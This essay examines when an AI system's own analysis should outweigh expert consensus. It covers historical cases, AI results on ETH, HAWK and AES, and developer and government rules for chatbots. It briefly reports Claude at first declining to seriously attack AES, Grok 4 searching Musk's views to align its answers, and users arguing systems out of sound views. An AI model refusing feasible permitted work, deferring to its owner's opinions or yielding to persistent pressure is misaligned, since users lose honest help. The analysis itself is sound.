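On 28 March 2020 the WHO tweeted that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" and described the opposite claim as misinformation. It held that the virus spread mainly through large droplets that soon fall to the ground, and through contaminated surfaces. Researchers had known of the virus for about three months, and no study had ruled out spread through the air, so the WHO could defensibly have said that it didn't yet know.

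In March 2020 hardly anyone had had time to look for airborne spread of the new virus, whereas in the vaccine case researchers had already looked hard for a link.

The WHO's advice came largely from an expert group on infection control. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* reports that most of the group's members were clinicians who specialised in hospital infections, and that throughout 2020 they engaged little with the physical evidence on aerosols (particles small enough to float). The US CDC also emphasised droplets at first, but both organisations had inherited this idea from the same tradition, so the CDC's agreement added little independent support. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the idea to the public health official Charles Chapin, who argued in 1910 that diseases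 rarely spread through the air. Before COVID-19, the field accepted airborne spread only for a few diseases that clearly infected people in other rooms.

There were practical reasons to prefer the droplet theory. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* connects the tweet to a worldwide shortage of protective equipment. It also describes a February press conference where the WHO's director-general called the virus airborne and then withdrew the word as "military". Under the WHO's guidance on biological weapons, officials treat an unknown respiratory germ as airborne until firm evidence shows otherwise. An outsider who found that rule could have asked why the organisation had reversed the burden of proof for a pandemic.

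Many of the dissenters studied how particles move through air, but most of the WHO's advisers didn't. In July 2020, 239 scientists in 32 countries supported an open letter setting out the evidence for airborne spread, and the WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*. The WHO acknowledged in April 2021 that aerosols were important and wrote plainly that December that the virus was airborne. Jimenez and colleagues include several of the WHO's leading critics, so their account of its motives may be one-sided, but the dates of the WHO's statements are public.

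Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "airborne." Many infection control doctors used it for spread over long distances, as with measles, while aerosol scientists also used it for particles inhaled close to an infected person. An outsider who asked whether everyone meant the same thing by it would have noticed the difference straight away.

### Which questions separated right from wrong?

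The table gives my judgement of each case on its date.

| Consensus and date | Direct evidence | Independence of sources | Incentives | Quality of dissent | Careful outsider's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer, 1964 | Strong; several methods | High | Mostly against the finding | High, but answered | Accept | Right |
| HIV causes AIDS, 2000 | Strong; includes randomised trials | High | Mixed; drug companies gained | Low by this date | Accept | Right |
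| Lysenko's biology, 1948 | Poor; failed promises | Almost none | Extreme pressure to agree | High | Reject | Wrong |
| Acid and stress cause most ulcers, 1980 | Good on acid's role, weak on first cause | Moderate | Moderate; drug sales | Almost none | Accept | Wrong |
| Infants at risk should avoid peanuts, 2000 | Very thin | Low | Probably fear of blame | Little | Treat as an untested precaution | Wrong |
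| COVID-19 is not airborne, March 2020 | Very thin | Low | Equipment shortages | Good | Suspend judgement | Wrong |

The most useful question was whether researchers had tested the exact claim in several ways. Both correct consensuses pass easily, while Lysenko's biology, the peanut advice and the WHO's statement clearly fail. The acid theory passes only if the claim is that acid contributes to ulcers, rather than that it starts them. Few outsiders in 1980 would have distinguished these claims.

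It also helped to check whether the majority had answered the best objection with evidence. Cornfield and colleagues explained why a hidden gene couldn't account for the risks of smoking. Lysenko's supporters called geneticists "fly breeders". The WHO labelled the airborne theory misinformation, while its experts largely didn't address the physics. This check doesn't help when nobody has raised the objection that matters, as with ulcers in 1980 and peanuts in 2000.

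The size of the majority didn't separate the cases where the consensus was right from those where it was wrong. Lysenko had the support of 86% of the speakers at his meeting, and ulcer specialists were close to unanimous that bacteria played no part. The dissenters' reputations were misleading. Fisher and Duesberg were eminent scientists, while Marshall was a young doctor with little research experience.

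Checking whether dissenters were punished would have flagged only Lysenkoism. Marshall and Warren published their theory in a leading journal, and aerosol scientists criticised the WHO openly, so the freedom to object didn't prevent either mistake. Incentives were also an unreliable guide. They made the smoking verdict more convincing because it went against a rich industry, but they would have cast some doubt on the correct HIV consensus and little on the mistaken peanut advice.

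The outsider's conclusions also differ in strength. Doubting the WHO in March 2020 meant treating airborne spread as possible, not certain. Someone who took the weak case for avoiding peanuts as proof that infants should eat them would have been right by luck, because the evidence for that came later.

### Hindsight and famous errors

Six cases are a weak test. The questions flagged three consensuses, and all three were wrong. But four of the six were wrong, so three picked at random would all be wrong 20% of the time. With only two correct consensuses, it's also hard to tell how often the questions flag correct ones. Even if they flagged half of all correct consensuses, there would be a one-in-four chance that they flagged neither of these two.

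The test is also partly circular, because the criteria should fit the famous failures that philosophers built them around. Tucker had Soviet biology in mind when he required that nobody coerce the people who agree, and Miller used ulcers to discuss shared bias. A better test would apply the questions to current disputes, record the answers, and compare them with what researchers find over the next twenty years.

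Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Anyone who knows about *H. pylori* knows to look at Palmer's stain. An outsider in 1980 would have had to question every method in every study, and would have found flaws in plenty of research that reached the right answer. The smoking evidence in 1964 included failed animal experiments and a puzzle about inhaling. If smoking had turned out to be harmless, historians would now describe these as obvious warnings.

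The histories can be unreliable. The usual explanation for the neglect of bacteria is that Palmer's study led researchers to drop the idea. Radomski and colleagues found that this explanation came mainly from Marshall and Warren, and that many philosophers had repeated it without adequate historical evidence. An AI system that found the story in a dozen books could easily mistake it for a dozen independent confirmations.

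Some outcomes may not be final either. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, a 2026 paper, argues that *H. pylori* is associated with ulcers but doesn't cause them. The objection that correlation isn't causation was a good one in 1984, but it is much weaker now because trials have since shown that ulcers return far less often after antibiotics clear the infection.

Famous cases are also almost no guide to how often consensus fails, because people remember the failures better than the successes, such as chemists' agreement on the composition of water. Suppose that 5% of consensuses turn out to be wrong, and that historians cover half of the wrong ones but only 2% of the ones that hold up. Errors would then make up 57% of the cases in the history books.

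### How often do tests overturn medical practice?

Counting every test a journal publishes avoids the bias towards famous cases. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all the original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, which the paper calls a reversal. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and the other 79 were inconclusive.

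Other counts are lower. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 1,644 randomised trials of established practices, or 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers leading cancer journals, reports 64 reversals in 495 trials, or 13%.

These rates probably overstate the chance that a given medical consensus is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt. An ethics committee would not let them withhold insulin from diabetic children to see whether it works. Suppose medicine has 1,000 established practices. Specialists doubt 100 of them, half of which are useless, and trust the other 900, of which 2% are useless. If researchers test 80 of the doubted practices and 20 of the trusted ones, they will overturn about 40%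 of those they test, although only 6.8% of all 1,000 are useless. Leading journals may push the rate up further if they prefer surprising results.

A reversal in these counts doesn't always prove that a practice fails, either. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include a trial that offered women yearly breast screening from about age 40. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the screened group, but the uncertainty ranged from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the trial neither ruled out chance nor showed that screening has no effect. Systematic reviews, which combine all the available studies, confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals. For most of the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

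The rates also concern medical practice, which often rests on a weaker consensus than an established finding does. Doctors have to treat patients before all the evidence is in, so a treatment can become standard because it sounds plausible and nothing better is available. By contrast, the claim that smoking causes lung cancer withstood years of hostile scrutiny before governments acted on it. The 40% rate is therefore most relevant to advice like the peanut guidance, which became official before anyone had run a trial. It is not evidence that two in five established scientific findings are false.

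## When should a system's own analysis count against the consensus?

An AI system that had read every paper on ulcers in 1980 might have noticed that Eddy Palmer's stain was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. It would have had to decide how much one flaw in one study should lower its confidence in what nearly every specialist believed. Philosophers disagree about whether a non-specialist facing such a conflict should set their own reasons aside or weigh them together with the experts' opinion. A system that serves a divided public also has some reason to describe the positions without judging between them.

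### Setting your own reasons aside

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that an authority's verdict replaces your own reasons. She adapts the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority and applies it when the authority is more likely than you to be right.

Michael Huemer's *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) compares three ways to respond to a disputed question: adopt the experts' view, suspend judgement, or study the arguments and decide for yourself. Huemer argues that the third is usually less reliable, because a layperson who studies the arguments for a few weeks will still know much less than the specialists and has no reason to think they are more biased than he is. If the specialists are divided, he has even less reason to expect to settle the question himself.

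An authority may say something monstrous. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a predatory expert, such as a religious leader who uses his standing to persuade a follower that abuse is right. A follower who has set aside all her own reasons has no grounds to object. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, replies that laypeople may use what they know from outside a field to question whether someone is an authority, but should not rely on their amateur views about the field itself. This answers the abuse case, since nobody needs training to recognise that abuse is wrong, but it doesn't help with Palmer's stain, because that objection is about the experts' own subject.

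### Weighing expert opinion with the rest

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose opinions we weigh with our other evidence. Christoph Jäger (2016) adds that people consult authorities partly to understand a subject, and that nobody can understand it if their only reason for each claim is that an expert believes it.

The two views often recommend the same answer. Suppose an authority is right 90% of the time, you are right 70% of the time, and your errors are independent. If you disagree, the authority is still 79% likely to be right, so you should accept its answer on either view. The views differ on how confident you should be. Someone who weighs both opinions will be 95% sure when they agree and 79% sure when they don't, while someone who follows preemption will be 90% sure in both cases.

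The answers can differ when some of your reasons are much stronger than others. Defenders of preemption reply that laypeople can't tell which of their reasons are strong, because bad arguments often seem convincing. This problem is more serious the more often people find convincing objections to true claims.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 consensuses are mistaken, and a system finds a seemingly decisive objection to half of the mistaken ones. If it always defers, it will make 100 mistakes. The table shows what happens if it follows its objections instead.

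| Sound consensuses it objects to | Chance that an objection is right | Mistakes if it follows every objection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 145 |
| 1% | 72% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 52 |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the system would do better to defer, in line with preemption, but it would be wrong to ignore its own analysis. The chance that the consensus is right falls from 95% to 66% when the system has an objection, and rises to 97% when it looks for one and finds nothing. It should therefore keep the experts' answer in both cases, but with much less confidence when it has an objection.

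How much an objection should count also depends on how often consensuses with similar support are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, an objection from the same system has a 9% chance of being right. If 40% are wrong, the reversal rate Prasad and colleagues found among tested medical practices, the chance is 87%. An equally reliable analysis should therefore barely affect a system's confidence that smoking causes cancer, but could reasonably have led it to reject the advice on peanuts.

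### What is different about an AI system?

Huemer's argument applies less well to an AI system, because it has read more than any person. Even a doctor who specialises in ulcers can't read every paper on them, let alone the related work in microbiology. But several other differences between AI systems and people are reasons for caution.

An AI system learns from text that contains the consensus, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. Suppose it mostly repeats that text, and objects to 10% of mistaken consensuses and 1% of sound ones. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favor of the consensus, because it would probably have agreed even if the consensus were mistaken. Its objections are much stronger evidence, since they are ten times as likely when the consensus is mistaken. This assumes that the system found the objection itself, rather than repeating one from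 a dissenter's website.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If a patient asks three independent doctors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If she asks a model three times, and it is also right 90% of the time but always gives the same answer, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. In practice answers vary somewhat between runs, so asking again can catch a random mistake, but not an error that comes from the training data.

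Users can also argue a system out of a sound view. If each new argument has a 2% chance of changing its answer, a user who tries fifty arguments will succeed about 64% of the time. The user could do this whether or not the consensus was sound, so a system should give little weight to an objection that it accepted only after a long argument.

Finally, AI systems are persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A persuasive system that wrongly rejects a consensus could convince a large share of the people who ask it, while an ordinary person making the same mistake will convince a few friends. The people who ask the system would also have trouble noticing the mistake, because skill at persuasion makes weak arguments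 sound strong too.

### Reporting positions without judging

These risks are the best argument for neutrality, which some developers ask of their models on political questions. If a few systems answer questions for billions of people, any bias in them could shift public opinion in the same direction everywhere, and nobody elected the companies that build them. A system that describes each position fairly leaves the decision to its users. It may also keep the trust of people who would stop listening if it sided with an institution they dislike.

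A system can't report positions without making judgements, because it has to choose which ones to include. Nobody wants it to include the case for a flat earth in every answer about geography. Giving each side equal space can also mislead. In the model by Weatherall and colleagues, a journalist who reported one result for each side greatly slowed the public's progress towards the truth. Similarly, telling a user only that the WHO and the US health secretary disagree about vaccines and autism leaves out the fact that the WHO examined 31 studies.

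Neutrality is also a rule about what to say, so it doesn't determine what a system should believe. A system needs some estimate of which side is right even to decide how much of the evidence to mention. The case for neutrality is strongest on the parts of a dispute that concern values, where neither the system nor the experts have special standing.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI refuted a belief that computer scientists had relied on for 27 years. The belief concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether any setting of a group of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each about three of the variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as n grows. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and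 Bill Gasarch, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 raised to a multiple of

n log log n / √(log n)

As n grows, this exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any c. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic then released its own refutation, and two researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, Cook (2026) described another simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

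Gasarch had drafted an account of the hypothesis about two years earlier and published it unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He called ETH "widely believed" and gave two reasons: many people had tried and failed to find a much faster algorithm, and he thought there wasn't one. He noted that the failures were not mathematical evidence, and wished for a theorem that would give the belief more support.

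The strength of a failed search as evidence depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. If a faster algorithm existed and researchers had a 50% chance of finding it by 2026, their failure would have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of ETH. Even if they had a 90% chance, the ratio would be only 10. Adding researchers doesn't raise that chance much if they all try similar techniques. On Miller's criteria, ETH was precisely worded and had survived many attempts to refute it, but it lacked the different kinds of evidence that supported the link between smoking and cancer.

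Some specialists were openly cautious. Ryan Williams of MIT said in an interview before the refutation that he did not believe the "strong" version of ETH, which makes a bolder claim about a more general puzzle. Williams also said, according to Peterman's *MIT Complexity Theorist*, that Impagliazzo had deliberately called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture, to make people think about something more controversial than their usual beliefs. He said the strong version was attractive partly because it made "a convenient worldview", since it implied that many textbook algorithms were already the best possible. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

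The experts' belief was therefore weaker than an institutional consensus such as the WHO's on vaccines. A system assessing the grounds for ETH in 2025 could have called it a reasonable working assumption with one main kind of support. The system would have had no basis for calling ETH false until someone found the algorithm.

Other beliefs like ETH have also been refuted. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented slightly faster algorithms, obtained by Anthropic's AI, for two other problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Gasarch counted four favourite assumptions of this kind, of which AI had refuted three and proved one.

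That is a poor guide to how often experts are wrong. Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) that a single algorithm can show that a problem is easier than people thought, while proving that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many. A proof of ETH would also have settled P versus NP, the field's most famous open question, so if ETH had been true, it would probably still be unproven, and nobody would count it as a success for the experts. Fortnow also complained that sceptics pick out the surprises and ignore the vast majority of theorems that turned out as expected.

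### HAWK and a cipher that Claude would not attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. After two years of expert review, it had reached the third round of a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

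The attack used a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could attack the scheme, but they had not determined whether HAWK had one that could be found efficiently. The experts therefore already knew of this gap in the case for HAWK, and its survival through two rounds of review showed only that nobody had yet exploited it. NIST publishes its candidates so that people can look for such flaws, and someone broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

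HAWK's designers had a strong incentive to find a mistake in the attack, but according to The Hacker News (2026), they confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published. Leiden University acknowledged the flaw in its own researchers' work in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Agreement from people who stand to lose by it is much better evidence than a second opinion from another copy of Claude.

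Anthropic also used the model to attack a weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used block cipher. At first Claude did not seriously try, replying that there was nothing easy to find because this was "the most-studied block cipher in existence". This is an argument from expert failure, like the one that supported ETH. It was a sensible reason to expect a low chance of success, but the search was still worth trying because it took little effort compared with the value of a result. After a researcher told it to search for new ideas and gave it a few more prompts, Claude found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack works on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds, so it doesn't threaten AES itself.

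A system can therefore defer to a consensus when it answers questions and still investigate whether the consensus is wrong. Ryan Williams did something similar with the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. He told Peterman that assuming it was false gave him good ideas, even though all his attempts to refute it had failed.

The AES episode also shows how easily users can sway a system. The researcher's messages contained encouragement but no evidence about the cipher. Here the encouragement led to a real discovery, but a user who wanted Claude to find that vaccines cause autism could send the same messages. The difference is that other people could test the attack on AES.

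### Why a proof survives selective reporting

Companies don't publish most of their models' failures. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. In drug research, hiding nine failed trials out of every ten would make the published successes almost worthless as evidence, because a useless drug sometimes passes by luck. But a correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed before it. Someone judging an AI system's objection to a consensus can therefore ignore how many objections it discarded, if they can check the one it kept.

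If readers can't check a system's argument themselves, it matters a great deal how many other arguments the system tried and discarded. Suppose a system tries a hundred independent arguments against a sound consensus, and each has a 1% chance of looking convincing by accident. The chance that at least one looks convincing is about 63%. A system that presents only its best argument is reporting selectively, as antidepressant companies did when they published mainly their favorable trials.

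### Where nobody can check the answer

Many contested questions depend on judgement, such as which of two imperfect studies deserves more weight. Researchers have few ways to measure how well AI makes such judgements, but they have tested a related skill, judging which research is worth doing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs each model's score was uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance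 and one scored below it.

This test measures agreement with experts, not truth. A model that correctly rated a neglected idea as promising would lose marks. The experts' own agreement was also modest. It was 53% before they discussed the proposals, and reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with confident verdicts and large gaps in score. The result therefore shows that models don't share these researchers' judgement, but it is weaker evidence that the models' judgement is worse.

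*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that research communities went on to publish. The proposals fell well short of human work, mainly because they failed to turn promising directions into concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. If those ideas were overlooked opportunities, at least some reviewers should have noticed, though reviewers from the same community might share its blind spots.

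Epoch AI's test was closer to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models struggled to pick out the key findings and tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

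That last weakness matters most here because weighing your own reasons against the experts' works only if you can judge how good your reasons are. A system that overrates its own work will produce too many false alarms. It therefore belongs in the top row of the table above and does better to keep the experts' answer. But Epoch AI's tasks were not disputes with a consensus, so nobody knows what a current system's false alarm rate would be. Researchers could estimate it by giving a system sound and unsound findings from a field it has not read about and counting how often it objects to each.

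### How far does checking settle the dispute?

Checking settles the clearest cases. Once someone can run an attack or verify a proof, the system's false alarm rate hardly matters, because the check will catch nearly all of its mistakes. There is then little reason for either preemption or neutrality. A system that still told people in November 2026 that ETH was probably true, or that opinions differed, would have been wrong.

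But checks vary in quality. Anyone with a computer can test an attack like the one on HAWK by choosing a secret key and seeing whether the program recovers it. No one has enough computing power to run the attack on AES, so two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the method was correct. A Lean proof falls in between. Gasarch warned in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that someone may mistranslate a theorem into Lean, and the computer will then verify a different claim. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement for this reason and found that it expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.

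A successful check also supports only the exact claim that was checked. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the published running time tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. So the refutation doesn't help anyone solve a real puzzle faster. Fortnow added that the results researchers had derived from ETH may still be true, although ETH no longer supports them. A system that inferred from the refutation that hard problems are now easy would be making a worse mistake than the experts who believed ETH.

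Most disputes about health or policy have no proof to check, but someone can often check individual steps. In 1980, verifying that bacteria cause ulcers would have taken years of trials, but a laboratory could quickly have tested whether Palmer's stain revealed spiral bacteria in a sample known to contain them. A negative result would have removed one of the main reasons for thinking that stomachs were sterile, without showing what caused ulcers. Similarly, a system that doubts a vaccine review can't rerun the studies, but it can show that the review left out a trial or miscopied a number.

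A system's own analysis should count more against the consensus on some parts of a dispute than on others. When the system can point to an error that others can confirm, it should say so, however many experts disagree, and lower its confidence in the consensus in proportion to how much the consensus depends on the error. If it has only an overall impression that the experts weighed the evidence badly, current results give it little reason to trust that impression over their judgment.

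The experts' reaction to a checkable objection is further evidence. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow had not verified the proof himself but already considered it safe to assume that ETH was false. Anthropic shared its attack with HAWK's designers in June, and they had confirmed it by the end of July. If specialists have examined an objection they could easily confirm and would be free to accept, and they reject it with reasons, the system has probably made a mistake. If they haven't examined it, their disagreement is only weak evidence that the objection is wrong.

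## What do developers and governments tell AI systems to do?

Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to follow the evidence, while Google's policy for its Gemini app treats medical consensus as a standard on health questions. Elon Musk's xAI has told its chatbot, Grok, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. The US and Chinese governments have added their own rules. America.gov, the US government's chatbot, has the simplest rule, which is to answer only from official sources. These rules lead to the same answer on most questions, but they can lead to different answers when an official body contradicts the research, as the CDC did on vaccines and autism in November 2025.

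Developers train a model to follow their rules, but whoever deploys it can add more through a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's question. A government can therefore restrict a model to official documents even if its developer wants it to weigh evidence.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence in a claim to match the evidence and reasoning, even if that puts Claude at odds with an official scientific or government body. Claude can still treat the body's verdict as evidence, but not as settling the question.

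On political topics, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, use neutral words and generally keep its own opinions to itself. This applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even to people who won't like it. For example, Claude should say "no" if a parent asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, but give the arguments on each side if asked whether schools should require it.

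Anthropic mostly leaves Claude to decide whether the evidence is clear. Askell and colleagues explain that the company prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules fail in situations nobody anticipated. "Follow the CDC" would have been such a rule. But they concede that clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, which would help against persistent users.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and to give each view attention in proportion to its support. It also tells them to state facts clearly even when they contradict the user's opinion. On moral questions, it says models should usually give context without taking a side.

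OpenAI also ranks the results of answering under uncertainty. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst, a confident wrong answer. OpenAI gives no numbers, but suppose these are worth 1, 0.6, 0, −1 and −4 points. A model should then answer plainly if it is at least 88% sure, hedge if it is between about 63% and 88% sure, and otherwise decline to answer. If a confident mistake had a larger penalty, as it might on a medical question, the model would need to be surer to answer without hedging. Either way, a model that is 99.9% sure about MMR shouldn't hedge merely because a politician disagrees.

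This approach depends on the model identifying reliable sources, and until November 2025 most people would have named the CDC as an obvious one. Under another of OpenAI's rules, text on a web page has no authority to give the model orders, but that rule doesn't determine how much weight the model should give to the page's claims.

Legal and reputational risk also gives both companies a reason to side with official bodies, whether or not those bodies are right. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its three main goals, and Anthropic considers the same risks in its more specific guidelines. A company probably faces less blame for repeating a health agency's mistake than for making one of its own. If several companies' chatbots agree with an agency, this shared caution may be part of the reason.

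OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, and Anthropic makes a similar admission, so how the models behave is a separate question.

### Google and xAI

Google's guidelines for the Gemini app are meant to prevent factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. One example is medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus or evidence-based medical practice. This example is closer to deference to institutional consensus than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules.

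Google's rule, which refers to both medical consensus and evidence-based practice, works well against fake cancer cures. In 2000, its effect on advice about peanut allergies would have depended on which standard Google enforced. The medical consensus then was that infants at risk of allergies should avoid peanuts, so a chatbot that followed consensus would have had to treat the opposite advice as dangerous. A chatbot that followed evidence-based practice could have noticed that no trial supported avoidance.

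xAI started publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after Grok had repeatedly raised "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The published version told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July xAI told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

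Taken literally, Grok's instruction not to defer blindly is almost the same as Anthropic's. But it singles out mainstream sources for suspicion, and a system that doubts only those will give too much weight to sources that disagree with them. For example, if Grok distrusted the WHO's vaccine committee, it should have distrusted a clinic selling autism treatments at least as much.

The instruction also did not stop Grok from deferring. In July 2025 users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question, although no one at xAI had ordered it to. xAI explained that when users asked Grok what it thought, it looked for what Musk or the company had said to align itself with them. The company then told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

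### What governments require

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, which it says include diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

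The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and obtain basic documents about each model, such as a summary of how the developer trained and tested it. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the original order, if an agency ends a contract because the vendor didn't comply, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

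The truth-seeking principle sounds much like OpenAI's rules, but a customer with its own view of the facts will enforce it. Suppose the US health department buys a chatbot that tells users plainly that vaccines don't cause autism. An official could object that the CDC's page makes the reliable information "contradictory", so the model should have acknowledged uncertainty. The vendor could reply that the page contains no new research. The order doesn't settle who is right, and only the vendor stands to lose money.

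China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that undermines state power or national unity. Providers must also take steps to make answers more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required the content itself to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee.

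A 2024 technical standard describes how providers test for this. They need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. To pass, it therefore has to answer some political questions in an acceptable way.

Agreement among ten Chinese chatbots on one of these political questions is almost no evidence that their answer is true, because the rules would require each of them to give it regardless. The rules create no such pressure on questions like whether a bridge design is safe.

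| Whose rule | Standard of truth | What to do if an official body contradicts the research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evidence and sound reasoning | Follow the evidence |
| OpenAI | Evidence and reliable sources | Give more weight to the better-supported view |
| Google, on health | Medical consensus or evidence-based practice | Probably follow the medical profession |
| xAI, 2025 | Grok's own analysis of varied sources | Follow that analysis |
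| US purchasing order | Historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity | Unclear; possibly report uncertainty |
| China | Accuracy within political limits | Follow the state on political questions |
| America.gov | Official federal sources | Repeat the official body |

### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about federal services. The site runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and within hours of the launch it was giving answers that contradicted the president.

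Associated Press reporters tested the America.gov chatbot on its first day, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). It told them that official sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the result of the 2020 election, and that recent warming comes largely from human greenhouse gas emissions, though Trump has called climate change a hoax. When Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, asked about Trump's claim that grocery prices had come "way down", the chatbot cited official price data showing that they hadn't.

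These answers were possible because statisticians and scientists at federal agencies had published findings that the president disliked, and those findings were still online. Deferring to official sources is different from deferring to the president as long as his appointees haven't rewritten the sources. They had rewritten sources on some subjects. In December 2025, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency removed fossil fuels from its web page on the causes of climate change, so the chatbot's answer about warming depended on which federal pages it found.

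The Associated Press found that the chatbot changed its answers while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Asked again about the 2020 election, it said it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. It answered Legum's question about grocery prices in the morning and refused to in the afternoon, but by the evening it was answering such questions again.

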